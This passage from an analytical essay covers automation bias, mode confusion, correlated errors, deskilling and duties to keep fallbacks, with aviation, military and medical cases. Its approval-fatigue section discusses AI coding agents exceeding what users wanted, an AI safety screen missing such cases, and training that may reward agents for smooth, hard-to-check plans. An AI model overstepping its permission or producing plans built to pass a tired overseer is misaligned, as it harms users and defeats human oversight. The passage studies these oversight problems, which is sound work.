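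The US Army's Patriot missile system is the best-known military case. Its radar tracks aircraft and missiles, and its software classifies them as friendly, unknown or hostile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to Kahn and colleagues, in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, which requires a person to confirm before it fires. In those incidents, the software misidentified the target and a person confirmed it.

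The US Navy has a very similar system, Aegis, on its ships. Both systems can fire without human input, and both let a person halt the engagement. The two services used them differently.

| | Army's Patriot | Navy's Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help identify each contact, even in automatic modes |
| Training | "Rote drills", according to critics | A 1991 manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might malfunction |
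| Earlier experience | Apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War | An Iraqi jet hit an American warship, the USS *Stark*, in 1987 |
| Worst error | Crews shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, killing three people | The USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people |

The Army made this choice because a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time to decide. But operators learned from the guidance, the drills and the earlier success to react fast and trust the system. The friendly-fire incidents followed from a series of failures in the software and displays as well as by the crews.

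The *Vincennes* incident makes it hard to conclude that the Navy's way is safer. Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats and had been warned of an attack, reported a military aircraft descending. They would have killed nobody if they had trusted Aegis. The incidents are too few, and their conditions too different, to tell which service made fewer errors overall. The comparison shows that people using the same technology can make opposite errors, depending on what their organisation teaches them to doubt.

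In a controlled study, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases. Each doctor could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but for half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. The doctors with correct recommendations scored 85 percent on average, and those with the planted errors scored 73 percent. The doctors had 75 minutes for the six cases, so lack of time can't explain much of the difference. The study was small and used written cases instead of real patients.

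Changing what the machine displays can reduce the damage. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, had pilots deal with ice on the wings or tail of a simulated aircraft. Some had a status display that showed where the ice was, and others had a command display that showed what to do. Both displays helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no display, and the command display did the most harm. A status display leaves the pilot to decide what to do, which gives her one more chance to notice that something doesn't fit. Deciding also takes longer, so a status display suits a missile crew less well.

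### Mode confusion

A mode is a setting that changes what a machine does with the same input. Mode confusion happens when someone acts on a wrong belief about which mode the machine is in. The action may be right for the mode the person has in mind.

On early Airbus A320s, pilots used one knob to set either an angle of descent or a rate of descent, depending on the mode. In January 1992 an A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019), a review of such accidents, reports evidence that the crew meant to select an angle of 3.3 degrees and instead selected a rate of 3,300 feet a minute. At a typical approach speed of 145 knots, an aircraft descending at 3.3 degrees loses about 850 feet a minute, so the A320 would have descended almost four times as fast as the crew intended.

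Pilots had confused descent rate with descent angle before the Strasbourg crash. In 1988 an A320 almost landed three miles short of Gatwick because it was in descent-rate mode when the crew wanted descent-angle mode. In 1990 a pilot approaching San Diego set 3,000 feet a minute instead of 3.0 degrees, but caught the mistake in time. After Strasbourg, Airbus changed the display to show descent rates as four digits, which are hard to mistake for an angle.

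It is hard to say how common mode confusion is. Gawron quotes a 1996 review by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in which lack of mode awareness was a factor in 6 percent of reports. The reviewers had expected a higher figure and suggested that people can't easily report what they were not aware of.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit, with the less experienced one flying. According to *Accident on 1st June 2009 to the Airbus A330-203* (2012), a report by BEA, France's air accident investigators, ice crystals first blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings disagreed, so the computers disconnected the autopilot and switched from their normal mode, normal law, to a reduced one, alternate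 law. The version of alternate law that the A330 entered lacks normal law's protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.

| Seconds after disconnection | Aircraft and displays | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At 35,000 feet; displayed speed soon drops from 275 to 60 knots | Flying pilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 11 | Aircraft is climbing | Other pilot says they have lost the speeds and mentions alternate law |
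| 31 | About 37,000 feet; one speed display is correct again | Other pilot has asked him several times to descend; he lowers the nose somewhat |
| 46 | Stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds | Flying pilot applies full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| 92 | Aircraft is stalled and falling | Other pilot takes control; flying pilot takes it back almost at once |
| 97 | Falling at about 10,000 feet a minute; the stall warning stops around this time | Captain returns |
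| 132 | Stall warning starts again | Flying pilot pushes the nose down |
| 222 | Still stalled | Both pilots move their sidesticks at once |
| 263 | Recording ends | |

Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. The BEA couldn't establish what the flying pilot believed, but it offers several possible explanations that involve modes. He may not have taken in the change to alternate law, although his colleague had read it out. Pilots commonly believed that this aircraft could not stall, which was roughly true in normal law. A pilot who still believed this would take a stall warning for another false alarm.

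The flight director may also have misled the flying pilot. It draws a pair of bars on the display to show where to point the nose. The bars vanished when the airspeed readings failed, then came back by themselves in a different mode, which called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Neither pilot said aloud that the mode had changed. The flying pilot may have followed the bars, believing they would keep him at his cruising altitude. Air France's procedure for unreliable airspeed tells crews to switch the flight director off, but the pilots never began it.

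He also seems to have feared that they were flying too fast. At one point, he cut the thrust and said he had "the impression we have speed". Flying too fast and approaching a stall can both shake an aircraft, and the pilots' training had wrongly linked the shaking to excess speed.

The stall warning then became misleading. The computers treated speed readings below 60 knots as invalid and turned off the warning when readings fell that low. In the stall, the aircraft's forward speed was so low that this happened. The warning first stopped at about the moment the captain entered the cockpit. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings rose and the warning came back. Anyone who used the warning as a guide would have learned to keep the nose up.

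Mode confusion doesn't adequately explain the first pull on the sidestick, which came within seconds. The aircraft would have been safe if the crew had held its attitude and thrust. But the BEA found that crews in earlier incidents had also taken the stall warning for a false one, so unusually bad piloting is too simple an explanation. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent and rejected them, but the string of messages they displayed to the crew described the consequences without giving the cause.

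Aircraft already display their modes, but this is a weak countermeasure. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007), in *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, tracked the eyes of twenty airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots looked at speed and altitude far more than at the mode labels, and often failed to notice when a mode changed by itself. Reducing the number of modes and preventing them from changing by themselves would probably help more. The BEA questioned whether the bars should ever reappear automatically, and suggested adding a visual signal to the spoken stall warning.

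### Conflicts over the controls

A person and a machine can also work against each other on the same aircraft. In April 1994 the crew of a China Airlines Airbus A300 were landing by hand at Nagoya when they accidentally put the flight guidance into go-around mode, the setting for abandoning a landing and climbing away. They pushed the nose down to stay on course. Then they engaged the autopilot, which was still in go-around mode and moved the tail's horizontal surface to push the nose up. The harder the crew pushed, the further out of balance the aircraft became. When they gave up and tried to climb, it pitched up steeply, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

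Gawron records much the same conflict on an Interflug A310 at Moscow in 1991. The autopilot disconnected with the aircraft badly out of balance, and its pitch swung to extremes several times before the crew regained control. The pilots of the 737 MAX later fought MCAS over the same tail surface, though they had not switched MCAS on.

A natural countermeasure is for the autopilot to disengage when the pilot pushes hard enough on the controls. Many autopilots did this, but on the A300 the function didn't work in go-around mode. Airbus had offered airlines a change to make it work, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

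The force needed to override an autopilot should be low enough that the pilot doesn't have to struggle against it, but high enough that she doesn't take control without knowing it. Near Miami in 1972, a light force on the control wheel of an Eastern Air Lines jet was enough to release the setting that held its altitude. The crew were busy with a landing gear problem and didn't hear the altitude alert, and the aircraft descended into the ground. An unmistakable signal at the moment of transfer reduces the risk of taking control unknowingly, which is why pilots say "I have control" and wait for an answer. On Air France 447, the two copilots took control from each other without that exchange.

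A task may also go undone because the human expects the machine to do it while the machine is set to leave it to the human. In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco with its engines at idle. The pilot expected the autothrottle to adjust the engines to hold the set speed, but he had unintentionally put it into a mode that left the throttles where they were until a pilot moved them. The aircraft should have been flying at 137 knots but slowed to 103 and hit a sea wall short of the runway, killing three people.

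Gawron quotes the investigators' finding that the complexity of these systems, together with inadequate manuals and training, made such an error more likely. The 777's autothrottle could normally activate itself if the speed fell too low, but not in this mode. A better design would default to a safe outcome when nobody acts. That outcome is easy to choose for speed on an approach, but much harder for a car whose driver has not responded to a request to take over.

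### Correlated errors

A hospital that wants to catch dangerous prescriptions might have software check each one and a pharmacist check it again. Suppose each misses 10 percent of the dangerous ones. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same prescription only 1 percent of the time. But if the pharmacist sees the software's verdict first, and then misses half of the dangerous prescriptions that the software missed, the pair will miss 5 percent.

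Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives a formula for this. He writes about AI systems that write software and check it, but the same arithmetic applies to any pair of checks:

$$P_{\text{both miss}} = P_{\text{machine misses}} \times P_{\text{reviewer misses}} + \text{Cov}$$

The covariance, Cov, measures how much the misses tend to occur together. It is zero if they are independent. In the example, it is 0.05 − 0.01, or 0.04. Ghanem also divides the actual rate of joint misses by the rate expected if they were independent. This ratio is 1 for independent checks and 5 for the pharmacist and the software.

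| Out of 1,000 faulty prescriptions | Independent | Correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Software misses | 100 | 100 |
| Pharmacist misses | 100 | 100 |
| Both miss | 10 | 50 |
| Pharmacist catches, of the 100 that the software missed | 90 | 50 |
| Pharmacist misses, of the 900 that the software caught | 90 | 50 |

The hospital can't detect the difference by testing the pharmacist and the software separately, because each still misses 10 percent of faults. In the correlated case, she does better on the faults that the software caught but worse on those it missed, which are the ones the hospital needs her to catch.

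Ghanem argues that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, but he doesn't measure the effect. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by showing 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82 percent of the time when the suggested rating was right, and 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were about 80 and 20 percent. So even the best group erred on slightly more than half of the wrong suggestions, close to the pharmacist's rate in the example.

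One countermeasure is for the reviewer to decide before seeing the machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and similar measures on 199 people. The measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Hospital staff might therefore click through the first step just to see the machine's answer. Deciding first also takes time that a missile crew does not have, though a pharmacist may.

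It doesn't guarantee independence either, because some faults are hard for everyone. Ghanem cites an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. He concludes that the second check needn't always be a person. A fixed rule that blocks any dose above a set limit may be less likely than a tired pharmacist to miss the same faults as the software, though only for the faults it covers. The hospital can test whether the reviewer tends to miss what the software misses by planting known faults and comparing the share she misses overall with the share she misses among those the software missed.

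### Approval fatigue

Software agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as finding a bug, editing the files and running the tests. Many stop and ask a person for approval before doing anything risky. Approval fatigue sets in when the person gets so many requests that she approves them without reading them.

*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 93 percent of the requests from the company's coding agent, Claude Code. That rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, since most of the requests are probably harmless and a careful person would approve those too. Suppose a programmer gets 200 requests a day and one in 2,000 is harmful. She will see a harmful request about once every ten working days, and if she approves everything, she will be right 99.95 percent of the time. Reading each request for 30 seconds would take her 100 minutes a day, while approving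 each one after five seconds would take about 17.

The agent does no work while it waits for her, so she gives up the slack, even though the waiting makes this arrangement look loosely coupled. The same is true of a technician whose robots stand in the corridor until he gives approval.

Some users solve the problem by no longer approving anything. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to be moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This may use their attention better, but they face the same difficulties as anyone who monitors a machine that usually works. The figures don't show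 whether experienced users interrupt the steps that matter.

In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. This could catch an operator who approves a long command in half a second, but it can't distinguish a careful overseer of a good agent from an inattentive one who waits a few seconds before each click. Planting requests that the operator should reject would do that better. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images.

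Asking people for approval less often seems more promising. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that it cut permission requests by 84 percent in its own use by running the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little damage. A person has to approve only actions that would reach outside the sandbox.

The company's auto mode instead has another AI model decide which actions are safe. In Anthropic's tests, this model blocked 0.4 percent of ordinary actions, but let through 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. Nobody has published how many of the same cases a tired programmer would let through, so it is unknown whether the model does better. Since the same company's models propose and screen the actions, their errors may be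 correlated.

### Whether better training would be enough

Someone might object that all these failures come down to poor training. The Patriot crews learned by rote, the Asiana pilots had inadequate instruction in the autothrottle, and the two copilots of Air France 447 had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew a stall was coming. On this view, good instruction could fix every problem with close coupling.

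Training does fix ignorance. A pilot who knows that alternate law removes the stall protection has a reason to believe the warning. Since 2019 American airlines have had to give pilots simulator practice in full stalls, and those copilots had never had such practice at high altitude. Training can also make people check more. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, let some trainees experience a diagnostic aid's failures while learning to use it. Those trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly than trainees who had only been told that it could fail, though still not completely.

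The evidence is worse for training as a cure for bias and inattention. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts and novices. They concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. The doctors in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The experienced radiologists made fewer errors, but they were still wrong about half the time when the AI was wrong.

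Air France 447 challenges the objection. All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed during the airline's latest training season, and the pilot who was flying had done it four months before the crash. None of them connected the exercise with the failure in flight. The BEA explains that simulator sessions follow a known script, so trainees more or less expect the failure and never experience the shock of a real one. The fault can also look different each time. In the simulator, it might be a simple disagreement between two dials, while the real crew faced a disconnected autopilot and a stream of alarms.

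Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested how 18 airline pilots responded to abnormal events. The pilots responded well to a stall or an engine failure when it happened the way they had practised, but their responses were slower and varied much more when the same event came as a surprise. Airlines should probably make their training scenarios less predictable. Skills also fade over the months and years between sessions, so pilots would need to repeat the training to keep any gain.

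Some of the failures would remain even with perfect training. Training could not make the A300's autopilot disconnect when the pilots pushed on the controls, or give a programmer time to read 200 requests. The Air France crew had 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning, and an altitude alarm sounded for 34 of those seconds.

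## How people come to depend on machines, and what they then owe

How much a machine's breakdown matters depends on what people can still do without it. The owner of a broken robot vacuum cleaner can sweep the floor or leave it dirty for a week, but if a hospital's delivery robots break down after the porters have gone, patients may be in serious pain within the hour.

### Use, reliance and dependence

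People use a machine when they have it do something for them, and rely on it when they make plans that assume it will work. A nurse relies on the delivery robot when she starts changing a dressing instead of walking to the pharmacy. People depend on a machine when they rely on it and could no longer meet the need in time without it. The patients on her ward may depend on the robot without knowing that it exists.

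People depend on a machine if, were it to stop now, they couldn't meet the need it serves before someone came to harm. Suppose a hospital robot is bringing a painkiller that a patient needs within half an hour, and a nurse could fetch it in 15 minutes. The nurse relies on the robot for that dose but doesn't depend on it. But all the robots may stop together. If they make 60 deliveries in the busiest hour and only five nurses can leave their wards, the nurses could make only 20 of those deliveries in that hour. The hospital therefore depends on its robots, even though a nurse could make any one delivery herself.

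The test should count only the people and equipment available at the time, so it excludes new porters the hospital couldn't hire by tonight. The answer also depends on how urgent the need is, since patients can wait until morning for clean sheets but not for insulin.

Dependence on a machine can be worthwhile. An old man who can live at home only because a robot lifts him out of bed depends on that robot, but he may have more control over his life than he would in a nursing home. In *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy*, Formosa (2021) makes a similar point about social robots, which interact with people through speech and gestures. These robots can make people's autonomy more vulnerable and weaken the abilities it requires, but they can also help people achieve more of what they value.

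### Lost skill, lost staff and lost knowledge

People can lose the alternative to a machine in several ways, which take different amounts of time to reverse.

| What has gone | Example in the hospital | How to get it back |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Nurses who used to work out drip rates by hand now make mistakes without the pump's software | Practice |
| Staff and equipment | The porters have left and their storeroom is now offices | Hiring, buying and rebuilding |
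| Knowledge of the task | Nobody remembers which wards the porters served first, or why | Finding former porters, or trial and error |

Managers know when they have lost staff, because they decided to cut the jobs and can see the savings. Lost skill is easier to miss, since a nurse who is out of practice still has the same job and licence. Lost knowledge may be the hardest to recover, because people often never wrote it down. For example, the porters may have known that one ward's evening delivery had to go first because its patients took their medicine with food, and new porters with new trolleys would still get this wrong.

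Some people depend on a machine without having lost a skill. A pacemaker keeps a patient's heart beating regularly, a job nobody ever did by hand.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people lose skill in exactly the tasks that designers leave to them. She was a psychologist at University College London, writing mainly about industrial plants where operators had once controlled the process by hand. Her argument goes roughly like this:

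1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator.
2. The operator's job is then mostly to watch the machine and take over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires skill at controlling the process and knowledge of how it behaves.
4. People keep this skill and knowledge by using them, which they rarely do while the machine works.
5. When the machine fails, something unusual is probably wrong, so the operator needs more skill than in normal running.
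6. So the operator is least prepared when the job is hardest.

Bainbridge compares how experienced and inexperienced operators change a plant's output by hand. An experienced operator makes a few well-timed adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. An inexperienced one overshoots and then keeps overcorrecting. After years of watching a screen, a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one". He also can't easily tell whether a fault or his own corrections are making the output swing.

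An operator who takes over during an alarm starts without a clear picture of the plant and has no time to form one. Operators who ran a process by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing.

Even asking the operator to monitor the computer makes little sense. The company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than he does, yet expects him to judge whether those decisions are right. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task.

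Bainbridge's most worrying point is that the first people to monitor an automated plant have skills from running it by hand, which their successors will never have had a chance to learn. A company could therefore see its operators handle the first few failures well and wrongly conclude that later operators will do the same. She adds that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators hardly ever have to intervene.

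Operators sometimes found their own solution. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. She suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them a simulator if that isn't possible. But faults that nobody has thought of can't be simulated, so she wants training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

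### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Some of the best recent evidence on how much skill people lose, and how fast, comes from colonoscopy. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious spots on her screen as she looks.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, asked whether doctors who regularly use AI during colonoscopies do worse without it. Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

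Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterward, the rate in colonoscopies done without AI was 22.4 percent. This drop of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The drop in adenoma detection could still have a cause other than lost skill, because the study was observational and had no comparison centres that stayed without AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the four centres used the freed capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. Their total colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they search for adenomas.

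The mix of patients also changed. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and whether patients were at least 60, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, an appraisal for the American College of Gastroenterology, thinks other differences between the patients probably still affected the result.

The colonoscopies with AI switched on raise another doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of them, also less than before the centres had AI, though that difference could be chance. Doctors could have lost skill that the software only partly made up for. But a change in patients or workload could also lower detection rates both with and without AI, even if no one lost skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed, and these matter more for cancer.

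A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no significant loss. It covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The Norwegian figures count patients with a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, while the Polish ones count patients with an adenoma, so the two aren't directly comparable.

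| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced, Norway | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

These results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary and fade once doctors work without AI again. But that recovery wouldn't help much in an outage, because doctors would lose the software while they were still used to having it.

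The Norwegian trial can't rule out a moderate loss either. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval runs from about 23 percent, which would be a fall, to about 31 percent, which would be a rise. The less experienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice in the last phase than in the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

Other studies also give some reason for optimism. Pedersen and colleagues cite research by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, although ordinary learning could again have affected the result. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better on measures of quality than those who trained without it, but only six doctors took part. *Augmentation or erosion?*,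 a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. That study is a reason for caution, but it is too early to tell hospitals that AI makes doctors worse.

### Pilots' manual flying

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. In a 2016 study, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann had 126 of them fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience, as Bainbridge's argument suggests. But the researchers did not assign pilots to long or short routes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

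In a 2014 experiment by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even if they said they rarely practised them, but they had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed.

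An airline that has pilots fly by hand on clear days, with every display working, may therefore be giving them practice in the skill that needs it least. Hand-flying still matters, though. Strauch, a retired American accident investigator, notes in his 2017 tribute to Bainbridge, also called *Ironies of Automation*, that a lack of manual practice played a role in an aviation accident.

### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

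Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise software agents and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight requires attention, critical judgment and knowledge of the task. Extended use of automation weakens all three, so people get worse at overseeing agents the longer they do it.

Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread to the agents through a feedback loop. Companies train some AI systems on people's approval. If tired overseers approve any plan that reads smoothly, training may reward agents for producing smooth, oversimplified plans, which are even harder to check.

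This is a position paper with no new measurements. Its evidence that people follow wrong advice and stop checking reliable machines is fairly strong, but these failures occur during a task and can happen to someone whose skills are intact. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. It includes programmers' own accounts of losing concentration, studies of other kinds of work, and what Mitchell and colleagues describe as initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Brain connectivity during essay writing is very different from the ability to spot a bad command. The paper presents no experiment that followed people overseeing agents for months to test whether they caught fewer errors than at the start.

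Overseeing an agent also differs somewhat from handing it a task. A programmer who carefully reads the code an agent writes practices reading code, though not writing it, and might even get better at finding mistakes. A programmer who only clicks "approve" practices neither reading nor writing.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people using a search engine evaluate results, while people using an agent have to authorise actions while its plan is still running. This difference may make adapting harder, but it doesn't show that adapting is impossible.

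The paper recommends that people regularly do the task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. It also suggests planting known errors to check whether overseers catch them. A company that planted errors from an overseer's first week would have some of the evidence the paper lacks. In the meantime, regular unaided work seems sensible where it is cheap, because a company that waits for proof may be left with no one who can do the task.

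### The vulnerable master

The problems discussed so far are practical, but Coeckelbergh treats dependence as a problem of power in *The Tragedy of the Master* (2015). He argues that the main danger is that people will remain the masters, rather than that robots will enslave them, as people often fear.

Coeckelbergh borrows from Hegel's story of a master and a slave. The master has the slave work on the world for him and only enjoys the results. The slave learns to make things, while the master comes to depend on skills he lacks. Coeckelbergh argues that automation threatens to put people in the master's position. They would be vulnerable because they depend on the machines, and alienated because they no longer deal with the world through their own work. They could also become automated themselves.

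A hospital manager who can order every robot in the building to start or stop may still be helpless when the network fails. Coeckelbergh notes that repairing a machine counts as work in the relevant sense, because it takes know-how, but monitoring one doesn't. On this view, a technician who can fix a robot is less alienated from it than the manager who commands it.

*What's Wrong with the Master?* (2025) argues against Hegel that the master depends on the slave only in a weak sense. Drawing on Frantz Fanon, it also argues that being a master is self-defeating only if the master wants certain things, such as recognition from an equal. Nobody wants recognition from a delivery robot, so that part of Hegel's story doesn't apply to machines. The objection about dependence matters more, because if the hospital could bring its porters back within the hour, it would have little reason to feel vulnerable.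 The comparison with Hegel can't show whether the hospital could do this, so each case still needs the test of removing the machine.

Coeckelbergh also questions the language of masters and slaves, partly because of what it assumes about people and technology. But he thinks it draws attention to relations among people, including power and unemployment, and this is the most useful part of his argument. When a hospital can't do without a robot, the robot gains nothing, but the manufacturer can raise the price of the service contract, and the porters have lost their jobs.

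### From dependence to a duty to provide backup

If people are vulnerable because someone else removed their alternatives, that person may owe them something:

1. Whoever makes others unable to do without a service exposes them to harm if it fails.
2. Anyone who exposes people to serious harm that is reasonably avoidable has a duty to limit it.
3. A working fallback is the way to limit the harm when a service fails.
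4. So whoever makes others unable to do without a service owes them a working fallback.

The hospital fits this argument well because it laid off its porters, the patients had no say, and a missed dose can do serious harm. The hospital can't excuse itself by saying that deliveries are more reliable on average than they used to be, just as a surgeon who saves more lives than her predecessor can't skip sterilising her instruments.

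A fallback is not the only way to limit the harm. The hospital could also make failures rarer, or keep a day's supply of urgent medicines on each ward so that a failure does no harm for the first day. The argument therefore supports a duty to make sure that people can get through a failure safely. A fallback is often the best way to do this because nobody can prevent every failure, but it need not be the old manual method.

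### Electricity and vaccines

Someone might object that the argument also implies that power companies and vaccine makers wrong the public by making it dependent on them, which few people believe. Modern cities depend on electricity and populations depend on vaccines, and no amount of manual work or skill could replace either.

Electricity is a weaker counterexample than it looks, because society already demands backup where failure would do harm quickly. Hospitals have generators and batteries because some patients would die within minutes of a power cut, while most households can wait a few hours for power to return. The backup is electricity from another source, so nobody has to stay trained in the methods that electricity replaced.

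Vaccines more easily pass the test of removing the machine, because vaccinated people usually stay protected for some time after the factory closes. The danger grows slowly as more children are born and immunity fades, which leaves time to use stockpiles or find another manufacturer. But if every source failed for years, treatment and quarantine would be poor substitutes, and people would die of diseases that vaccines would have prevented.

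That possibility is no reason to withhold vaccines, since people would be worse off without them from the start. Bainbridge says nobody should build a plant that can fail within seconds if reliable automatic protection is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Her rule is reasonable for a plant society can do without. For a vaccine or a pacemaker, the harm from failure has to be compared with the harm of never having it. If no fallback exists, the provider still has a duty to make failure rare and tell people about the risk.

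The objection therefore succeeds against a general duty to preserve old skills, but it doesn't excuse a hospital that got rid of a workable alternative to save money.

### Who owes the duty

The hospital is the obvious candidate to bear these duties because it removed the alternative to the robots and kept the savings. The manufacturer has duties too, because it knows more than the hospital about how the robots fail, and it can stop supporting them. It should tell the hospital how long an outage might last and give plenty of notice before it ends support. Mitchell and colleagues divide responsibility for AI agents in a similar way. They say that developers should build systems that help overseers concentrate, and that organisations using these systems should keep their staff in practice.

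A company that goes out of business can do little to fulfill its duty to the people who depend on its machines. In 2020 the American company Second Sight nearly went out of business and laid off most of its staff. More than 350 blind people had its artificial retinas, and many could no longer count on repairs. The argument applies to them less directly than to the hospital's patients, because the company hadn't taken away an ability they once had. But they had undergone surgery and built their routines around the device. A regulator could require companies that sell such devices to set aside money for continued support, or to release the information others would need to provide it.

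Sometimes dependence results from many organisations' separate decisions, each of which would have been fairly safe on its own. A hospital that replaces its porters with robots can borrow porters from a neighbour in an emergency, but not if every hospital in the region has done the same. Only a public authority is likely to notice this in time, so it should keep track of what the region could still do without the robots.

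People can also accept some risks for themselves. A factory owner who buys robots without a backup may lose a week's production, and that is mainly her own affair. The hospital can't accept the risk of a missed dose for a patient in the same way.

### The cost of keeping old skills

Keeping people in practice can harm patients as well as cost money. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of patients with AI and 36.7 percent without it, a difference of 8 percentage points. Suppose a hospital turns the software off for one patient in ten to keep its doctors in practice. Out of 10,000 patients, doctors would examine 1,000 without AI and miss adenomas in about 80 of them that they would have found with it.

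Suppose also that this practice prevents the whole 6-point loss in the Polish study, and that the software is unavailable 1 percent of the time. The practice would then help about 6 of the 100 patients examined during outages. The software would have to be unavailable about 13 percent of the time for the practice to help as many patients as it harms.

The calculation would come out differently if AI added little, as it did for the experienced Norwegian doctors, because turning it off would then do patients almost no harm. The calculation also leaves out software mistakes that a well-practised doctor would catch on an ordinary day. Recorded examinations might let doctors practise without putting patients at risk, though doctors would have to test whether this preserves the same skill. Bainbridge regards a realistic simulator as a necessary cost if operators need to react quickly and accurately.

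The cost of a machine should include the cost of its backup. If the hospital saves €600,000 a year by letting its porters go, and adequate cover for outages would cost €120,000, the robots save it €480,000. If adequate cover would cost €700,000, the robots save money only if the hospital goes without it and leaves patients to bear the risk of a failure.

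## Fallback control for a single machine

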